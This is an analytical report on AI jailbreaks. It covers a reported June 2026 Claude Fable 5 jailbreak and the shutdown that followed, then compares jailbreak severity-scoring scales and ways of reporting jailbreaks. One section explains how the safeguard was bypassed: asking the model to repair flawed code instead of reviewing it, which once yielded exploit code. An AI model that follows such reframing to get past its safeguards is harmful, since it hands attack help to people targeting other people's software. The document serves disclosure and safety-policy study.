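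Redacted transcripts let readers see what a model produced. Timm and colleagues printed two shortened examples, with the harmful request but not the jailbreak, and sent the full versions to the companies concerned. The MATS researcher published excerpts without quantities and procedures. Readers can tell whether a model refused, hedged or tried to help, but not whether its instructions would work, because the redactions remove the details an expert would need to judge that. Readers also can't confirm that a transcript is genuine. A useful transcript of a coding agent would also have to include its tool calls and the files it wrote.

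Anyone with the full prompt and access to the model can repeat the attack. JailbreakBench also records the attack's settings, success rate and number of queries, so readers can check more than whether it worked once. On a hosted model, though, the attack may be repeatable only until the developer changes something. After that, a failed attempt could mean that the original claim was false or that the developer has fixed the flaw. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because researchers can keep the same version and test it years later. Attackers can keep that version too, so a prompt published for an open-weight model is easier to verify but also stays dangerous for longer.

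## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone for almost three weeks. The people who had seen the evidence published only summaries of it, so outsiders had to judge from competing descriptions whether the danger justified the controls.

### From release to return

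Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was also worried about other companies' models.

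Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. According to Fortune (2026), it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

On June 12 the government told Anthropic to withdraw both models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and cited only a "national security threat". But an official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company.

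Anthropic kept the models online, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to offer either model abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all customers. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick when he realised the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

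Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers found

No public copy of Amazon's report has turned up. The best description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who reviewed it at Anthropic's request. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it.

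The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. They then took a series of manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) explains in *Fix this code* that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in other people's software. But Moussouris considers such repairs the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and she doesn't accept that the researchers bypassed a safeguard.

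Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing repairs. These could be the same thing, since one way to test a repair is to attack the repaired program, but readers can't tell without the report. Anthropic's first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and no exploit code.

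### The government's account

CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a longer account that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave on June 13. Sacks wrote that the partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his view, a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

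Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company never refused to resolve the issue, and another source who says Anthropic initially maintained that there was no real issue. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic offered to work on the problem but wouldn't take the model down in the meantime.

In the letter, Lutnick instead cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That fear had been growing before anyone jailbroke Fable 5. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company suspected of links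 to China, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, but in the same statement it said it had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. Its complaint was about what the government had shown it. That is a fair objection to the procedure, but it does little to establish how serious the jailbreak was.

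The company also called the jailbreak narrow, because it only led the model to find and repair flaws in a particular codebase. Anthropic had never claimed that Fable 5 was impossible to jailbreak, and had reported AISI's jailbreak, described earlier, in the document it published with the model. The administration used this openness against the company, and one official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

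Anthropic's most important claim was that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All the models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no new capability in the cases Amazon examined.

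But it doesn't show what the technique could do in harder cases. Flaws that Haiku 4.5 can exploit are too easy to show whether the technique also exposes abilities that only Mythos has. A better test would use code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and check whether asking Fable 5 to repair the code gets it to reveal them. No public test of this kind has turned up. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which may be true, but Amazon's examples can't prove it.

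### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could test parts of these accounts, but seldom the parts in dispute.

| Claim | Source of the claim | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 refused to review flawed code but agreed to repair it | Moussouris, from Amazon's report | Possible from June 9 to 12, then impossible while the model was offline. The new classifier now interferes with the test |
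| Weaker models can find the same flaws | Anthropic | Their general ability, but not their results on Amazon's samples |
| The jailbreak was narrow | Anthropic | Very little without the full method and the original safeguards |
| Anthropic's first changes were inadequate | A US official | Nothing without the government's test results |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Similar requests, but not the original test set |

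The shutdown made checking harder because it removed the model just as people began to argue about it. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do similar code reviews. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. Their experience supports the general claim about other models, but they couldn't confirm what happened in Amazon's tests.

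Moussouris had read the report, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer. She said the company wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic passage quoted in Willison (2026). She co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Axios reports that the administration nevertheless viewed her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics are no reason to doubt her description of the experiment, but the administration would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer whom both sides had chosen.

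No independent replication has turned up either. Maynard's *How I Fixed Five API Vulnerabilities with One Prompt* describes how Fable 5 found and repaired five flaws in his software after an ordinary request. This fits Moussouris's view that such work is routine, but it is one person's experience with different code.

Nicola Franco, of the institute AI4I, ran a larger test with hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The best attack worked on 6.1% of the requests with Fable 5 and 11.5% with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was therefore harder to break, but the test covered many types of harm, and its results are not evidence about Amazon's technique.

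The newsletter also says Amazon found the same behaviour in other companies' models, but Anthropic describes that comparison as its own testing. The result would be more convincing coming from Amazon, which raised the alarm, than from Anthropic, which was trying to get its model back online.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.

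Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and requests whose correct score is 60 or more are harmful. A jailbreak disguises requests so that they score 15 points too low. If the classifier blocks everything from 60 upwards, a harmful request that should score 70 will score 55 and get through. If it blocks everything from 40 upwards, the jailbreak works only for requests that should score below 55, none of which are harmful. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users whose requests score between 40 and 60. A stronger jailbreak that lowers scores by 40 points would still get harmful requests through.

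According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any of its earlier models, and users complained that it was too restrictive. The company classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

The label "minor" deserves some caution because Anthropic decides where the harmful region begins. Anthropic itself gives searching for vulnerabilities as an example of ambiguous behaviour, a step beyond probably harmless. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, and once to write an exploit. The label is consistent with Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak, which includes some that reach ambiguous behaviour, but this means it covers more than requests in the safety margin.

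### The new classifier and its cost

To bring Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, but doesn't say how many attempts that figure is based on. It also says that when an attempt does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

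The substitute, Opus 4.8, is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests, so an attacker with Amazon's samples might get much the same help after being blocked. The classifier makes more sense as protection against harder cases, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour without weakening the model for defence. The 99% figure suggests Anthropic could block it, but the company admits the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure for the increase. Even a low error rate could affect many people, because attackers are rare. If one repair request in 10,000 came from an attacker, and the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would stop about 100 honest requests for every malicious one.

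Accounts of the government's verdict differ. Anthropic writes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's earlier changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. The two accounts are compatible, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that worries an agency. But CAISI's assessment doesn't seem to be public, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted after the partial return that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns.

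### What secrecy achieved

Secrecy kept the full procedure from spreading, but the basic idea became public almost immediately. Anthropic described it in general terms on the night of the order, and within three days Moussouris and the press had published the wording of the request. This probably did little harm, because honest programmers make such requests every day and nobody could try this one on Fable 5 while the model was offline.

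The code samples, the manual steps, the model's answers and the government's test results stayed private, although people needed them to judge severity. Only some of these details could have helped an attacker. Part of Amazon's material was open-source code with flaws that were already public. Anthropic or Amazon could perhaps have named those flaws and published the weaker models' answers without releasing the exploit or the manual steps. Outsiders could then have checked Anthropic's main claim while Fable 5 was still offline.

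The order was also secret. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on June 16. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

### The case for the order and the case against it

The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own warning that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. When Amazon, a major investor with little obvious reason to hurt the company, reported a way around those safeguards, officials could not know within a day how far it went. They could reverse a shutdown later, but not a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. On this view, it hardly matters that Amazon's examples were easy, because any bypass is evidence that the safeguards are weaker than Anthropic believed. Anthropic also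 kept the model online while it argued that the finding was unimportant.

This reasoning supports a short pause for Fable 5 better than it supports the actual order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and only trusted partners could use it, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence of the risk from Mythos 5. Yet the order took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend their systems. Officials may have had good reasons to worry about who could use Mythos, but they needed evidence about its users to support that concern.

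The best argument against the order is that no developer can provide what the government demanded, because every leading model has some jailbreak. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. An administration official told Axios that other models are not national security threats because they fall short of the bar Mythos set. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the case for the order depend on whether the jailbreak gave users abilities that only Mythos has, and the public evidence doesn't show that it did. The order also took a useful tool away from defenders, while attackers could turn to other models.

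The legal basis was also weak. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but his order covered foreign nationals everywhere. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether answering a prompt exports anything, since the user never receives the model itself, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay considers that argument weak under existing rules, which don't count potential access alone as release of a technology.

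*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick, raised questions about what this use of export powers meant for other AI companies. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order five days later.

On the public evidence, a pause of a few days while CAISI repeated Amazon's tests would have been much easier to defend than a worldwide shutdown of two models. Officials had no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a pause or a shutdown. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. The government's influence also extended to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, according to Semafor's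 *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

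## How the severity of a jailbreak is scored

Most people who have to respond to a jailbreak never see the prompt. A company that uses the model must decide whether to keep using it, an official whether to intervene, and other developers how urgently to test their own models. All of them rely on someone else's description of how severe the jailbreak is. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, one side called the jailbreak minor, the other said it gave people access to a cyberweapon, and they had no common scale for judging its severity.

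Software security has had such a scale for almost twenty years. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a number from 0 to 10, which vendors, security teams and regulators use as a common reference. Anthropic drafted a similar scale for jailbreaks in the summer of 2026. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released another. Both cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so neither would rate one that extracts instructions for a biological weapon.

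### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale shortly after Fable 5 came back online. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners, public attack kits and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds it up, and that would have severe consequences if misused.
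- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. A prompt that works on the first try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
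- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. A technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

Capability gain depends on how useful the output is to someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker has to know about language models. If a jailbreak takes an experienced prompter a whole day but produces an attack that few human experts could write, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A one-line prompt that produces a textbook exercise would score low on capability gain and high on ease.

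The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick out the real ones. Anthropic lowers the score in these cases because the jailbreak was supposed to replace that expert.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, like those in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

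Risk is usually calculated by multiplying harm by likelihood. Adding the scores has a similar effect if they work roughly like logarithms, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers behind them. If each point stood for a threefold increase in danger, for example, a jailbreak that scored three points higher than another would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous. Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit", so it isn't suited to exact calculations of this kind.

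Two rules modify the sum. Under one, if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. This needs a special rule because the scores are added, so a zero for capability gain wouldn't by itself make the total zero. Even "Do Anything Now", the early ChatGPT jailbreak, might have been rated CJS-0 if ChatGPT could then tell a hacker nothing that a search engine couldn't.

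The other rule lets graders use their judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. They can raise it if a jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. If the technique works on only that flaw and its finder has kept it secret, it scores 0 on both breadth and discoverability, so the total could be fairly low. But the flaw could still be exploited after the developer blocked the jailbreak. Anthropic also lists two other reasons to raise the level, which are that the developer can't mitigate the jailbreak soon or that it becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

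### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what else is available, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used Java logging library. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had discovered Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would be rated severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner now detects it, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

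A serious jailbreak can become trivial when other companies release better models, even if the developer changes nothing. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison, so that readers can tell whether it still holds.

The baseline also affects which requests Anthropic tries to block. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while those that other models can find fall into a lower-risk category. As other models improve, Anthropic can relax its safeguards and give lower ratings to the jailbreaks that get past them.

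It makes sense to score a jailbreak as less severe when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, because blocking that help inconveniences honest users and barely slows attackers. But if graders count help that attackers can get by jailbreaking other models, one company's poor safeguards lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at other companies. Graders could avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with what other models provide when their safeguards are working.

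The rule about zero gain also supports Anthropic's argument in June that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. If Anthropic is right, Amazon's examples would rate CJS-0, though the same technique might rate higher on harder material.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Kumari lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which match the CJS axes almost one to one. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that graders rate each factor from 0 to 3, and that the result combines the severity of a jailbreak with the likelihood that someone will use it. Presumably, capability gain and scope determine the severity, and the two "ease" factors determine the likelihood.

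The main difference is how they use capability gain. Anthropic's draft treats it specially only when it is zero, and otherwise adds it to three other numbers. In the Forum's framework, it sets a floor and a ceiling for the final rating. A jailbreak that adds a lot to attackers' capabilities can't get a very low rating just because it is difficult to use, and one that adds little can't get a very high rating just because it is widely available.

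Both limits fix a weakness in simply adding up the scores. A public prompt might work on dozens of tasks at the first attempt but give attackers only slightly more than they already had. Under Anthropic's draft, it would score near the maximum on three of the four axes, and its total could put it in a high band, which the Forum's ceiling would prevent. A secret technique that is hard to use might instead expose one devastating ability. Anthropic's draft would rate it higher only if a grader chose to raise the level, whereas the Forum's floor would raise it automatically.

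The framework is still provisional, and Ferreira reports that people should not rely on it yet. The Forum plans to test it on various jailbreaks and is accepting comments until December 21, 2026. Like those in Anthropic's draft, the framework's ratings will go out of date because the baseline for capability gain changes.

### The axes proposed at CNAS

CNAS published its own proposal, written for the US government, on June 26, 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is similar to Anthropic's breadth but extends to jailbreaks that work in several unrelated fields. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the model's output is and whether people could have got it elsewhere.

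Depth records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. The industry scales have no direct equivalent. The measure is particularly useful for coding agents. For example, the depth rating of AISI's Fable 5 jailbreak would have risen when the testers extended it from single exchanges to agentic tasks. Under Anthropic's draft, the same change might raise the score for capability gain or breadth, but the rating wouldn't show that the jailbreak now worked on an agent.

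Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. A single sophisticated team is at one end of the scale, followed by moderately capable groups that share methods. CNAS also separates openly publishing a technique from openly publishing a prompt. People can paste a published prompt without having to work out for themselves how to turn the technique into a prompt that works.

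Anthropic's draft doesn't clearly distinguish a jailbreak's general method from its working prompts. It gives the full discoverability score to a "technique that is already public", but it also describes discoverability as how easily an attacker can get the "recipe". Kumar and Maple described the stages of their attack on GitHub Copilot and withheld the prompts. A grader who took "technique" to mean the general method would score their jailbreak as if they had published the prompts too, while one who took it to mean the working prompts would give a lower score. Researchers need to know which reading applies, because under the first they get no credit for withholding their prompts.

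### One jailbreak, scored twice

Suppose a red-teamer discovers a template that gets a coding agent to find and exploit flaws in several kinds of web software. Other available models miss some of these flaws. The template usually works by the second try. She reports it to the developer and tells nobody else.

A month later, before the developer has found a fix, someone leaks the template and it appears on a public forum. On Anthropic's scale, only one of the four scores changes:

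| Axis | Held by a trusted reporter | Posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Depends on the flaws it finds | The same |
| Breadth | Depends on the kinds of software it works on | The same |
| Ease of weaponization | High, because it works within two tries | The same |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score |

The prompt and the model are unchanged, but the total rises by the full value of the discoverability axis. Ease of weaponization stays the same because Anthropic scores it assuming the attacker already has the recipe. If the technique had no capability gain, the jailbreak would be CJS-0 with or without the leak.

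On CNAS's axes, the jailbreak would rate near the bottom for diffusion before the leak and at the top afterwards. If the red-teamer had instead published a general description, the rating would have fallen in between, because skilled readers could have tried to rebuild the template but everyone else would have had nothing to paste.

The change in rating is reasonable if the purpose is to decide how urgently to act. A developer can take a few weeks over a careful fix when only one trustworthy person has the prompt, but may have only hours once it is on a forum. However, the rating is useful for this only if someone updates it after a leak, because a company that read the old rating would otherwise have no reason to think the danger had changed.

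### Would two graders agree?

Breadth and ease of weaponization are fairly simple to measure. Testers who have the prompt can count how many tasks it works on and how many tries it takes. Capability gain is harder to measure because the grader has to judge how useful the output is to an attacker and what every other available tool could have produced.

Experts find such judgements difficult. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. They used a modified Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Their confidence varied greatly. Scoring capability gain requires much the same kind of estimate, but the specialists estimated risks in general and didn't grade jailbreaks, so the study can't show how often two graders would reach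 the same CJS level.

A one-point disagreement about capability gain can also move the final rating by several levels. For example, two graders might score a public prompt that is broad and easy to use. One thinks it adds nothing to existing tools, so they give it 0 for capability gain, stop there and report CJS-0. The other sees a slight gain, gives it 1 and adds high scores from the other three axes. The Forum's ceiling should narrow this gap, because a slight gain would limit the second grader's rating.

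An older scoring system avoids most of these judgements. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a formula that gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *S* + 0.3 × *F*)

Here *V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models it affects, *S* is the share of subjects an attacker can adapt it to, and *F* is the average fidelity of the output. 0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that scores 6.95. It affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces output with 80% fidelity.

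0DIN's formula is easier to apply consistently, because two people with the same test results would calculate the same score. It has no term for secrecy, so posting the prompt online wouldn't change the score. It also has no term for capability gain, which is what an official in the Fable 5 dispute most needed to know about. A jailbreak that gets every model to repeat freely available information could therefore outscore one that gets a single model to write an attack that most experts couldn't.

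The Forum could measure how serious the problem is by asking several people to rate the same jailbreaks independently and publishing how often they agree. Graders can also help readers by reporting all four scores as well as the overall level, because a medium rating alone might mean either a powerful technique that one person knows about or a weak one that everybody has, and these need different responses.

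### Who does the grading

The developer currently usually has the most influence on the rating. It receives the report, knows how its safeguards work and can run the same request on a version of the model without them. An outsider who has only the prompt would struggle to make that comparison.

Anthropic also has reasons to prefer a low rating. It lost the use of two models for weeks in June because officials considered a jailbreak serious. Sometimes it also decides how much it owes the person who reports a jailbreak. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers biological threats, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic sets the amount with an internal rubric and decides what counts as substantial harmful information at its "sole criteria and discretion". That sum is trivial for a company of its size, and protecting its reputation is probably a much stronger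 incentive.

The rule that judgement can only raise a level prevents a developer from calculating CJS-3 and announcing CJS-1, but it offers limited protection because the scores used in the calculation also depend on judgement. A developer that wants a low rating can choose a generous baseline and conclude that capability gain is 0. It can sincerely believe this conclusion, which makes the bias harder to detect.

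Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* complains that Anthropic is trying to set rules for the whole industry. It agrees with the company that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, but admits to knowing very little about the specifics. The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors who score their own flaws. It would prefer an organisation with broader membership, ideally OWASP, a non-profit body for software security that is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The newsletter's author acknowledges being a founding member of AIVSS. Other founding members come from government agencies, banks and AI developers, including Anthropic.

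Letting the finder score the jailbreak wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, since finders gain attention and sometimes money from a high rating. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reports that Oracle scored a recent software flaw at 8.1 ("high"), while Calif, the security firm that found it, scored it at 9.2 ("critical"). They used different versions of CVSS, which may explain part of the gap, so the difference doesn't prove that either was biased. But it shows that even a mature scale can produce two official-looking scores for the same flaw, each from a party with something to gain.

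CNAS wants government agencies to reproduce and assess jailbreaks themselves. Even without such checks, a developer could make its own rating easier to trust by naming the tools in its baseline and publishing their output on harmless test cases. Vague claims about severity are much less useful. For example, Anthropic's September statement about "critical severity" jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 would be more informative if readers knew whether "critical" meant CJS-4.

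### What a severity score leaves out

Experience with CVSS suggests that even accurate ratings can mislead people who use them for the wrong purpose. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. Severity scores don't show whether criminals are using a flaw or whether they can reach it on a particular organisation's systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

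Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses data on real attacks from several security companies. According to the newsletter, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be valuable but hard to build, because most evidence of their use is in the developers' stored sessions.

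Resilient Cyber also objects that the CJS axes ignore where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. This gap is serious when the attacker is manipulating somebody else's agent, but it matters less in cases like GTG-1002, where the attackers ran their own copies of Claude Code and connected them to whatever tools they wanted. A single rating from the developer can describe attacks like GTG-1002 reasonably well, but each organisation has to work out for itself how dangerous a jailbreak of its own agents would be. The newsletter doubts that most will, because most never did the equivalent work with CVSS.

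### When secrecy counts as safety

The most questionable part of Anthropic's draft is the rule that gives a jailbreak 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Mitchell describes the axis as running from techniques that are already public, through those that testers can find with standard effort, to those that need specialist work and confidential reporting. But Anthropic joins the last two conditions with "and/or". Under a literal reading, a jailbreak that any competent tester could find in an afternoon still scores 0 if its first finder is trusted and keeps it confidential.

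Withholding a jailbreak prompt doesn't stop other people from looking for one. Pliny, for instance, independently found a prompt much like the MATS researcher's. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, withholding one does very little because an attacker can use any of the others.

Keeping a jailbreak prompt secret protects the public better on models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where jailbreaks are much harder to find. If a jailbreak takes months of expert work to find, a score of 0 is fair as long as the prompt stays private. But the rule gives the same score to models with weaker safeguards, which makes them look safer than they are.

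Secrets also leak. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Java4Shell became public in November 2026 after some information leaked before the planned disclosure, weeks after a similar leak involving another flaw. The press published the wording of Amazon's request to Fable 5 within days of the government's order. Even a trustworthy person who reports a flaw may have to share the details with a developer, several government agencies and other affected companies, any of which could leak them.

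A developer that underestimates the severity of a confidential jailbreak may take longer to fix it, which gives other people more time to find it. The rule also makes it easy to blame a researcher who publishes, because the rating goes up on the day of publication even if criminals had been using the method for months.

The Forum's wording may handle this better. As Kumari describes it, ease of discovery measures how easily others can find and reproduce the technique. Others would include people who find it independently, so a simple jailbreak would score high even if its finder kept it private.

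Graders could also split Anthropic's discoverability axis into an estimate of how many hours or dollars a skilled person would need to find the jailbreak again and a record of who has it now. AISI and FAR.AI already report their results in such units. A developer could then publish two ratings for a confidential jailbreak, one that applies now and one that would apply if the prompt leaked. In the example of the leaked template, companies that used the model would have known a month in advance how serious a leak would be.

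## How jailbreaks are reported and who may publish them

Developers often depend on outsiders to find jailbreaks, but there is no standard way for outsiders to report one, and developers have different rules about what a finder may say afterwards. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) write in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* that AI companies are starting to adapt their disclosure practices, but that these practices remain largely undocumented.

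Suppose a researcher who doesn't work for an AI company has found a prompt that makes coding agents from several developers write attack code and explain how to produce a chemical weapon. She wants the developers to fix the problem, and later she would like to tell other people what she found.

### Finding somewhere to report

Someone who finds a jailbreak may not know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the options, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. The forms range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on MITRE's.

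Most programmes for reporting security flaws don't accept jailbreaks. Anthropic limits its main security bounty to faults in its infrastructure and code, and asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for harmful behaviour by its agents. It accepts prompt injections that hijack someone's agent at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks.

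The table shows the main options for reporting jailbreaks. The entries for the biological programmes and the public form come from the companies' own terms, dated between March and July 2026. The other entries come mainly from what Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August, so details may have changed by December.

| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can report | What the finder may publish | Reward |
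|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal, for biological risks, on GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants | Very little, under a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, for biological threats | Accepted applicants | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic's public form | Universal, for biological threats | Apparently anyone | No terms stated | None stated |
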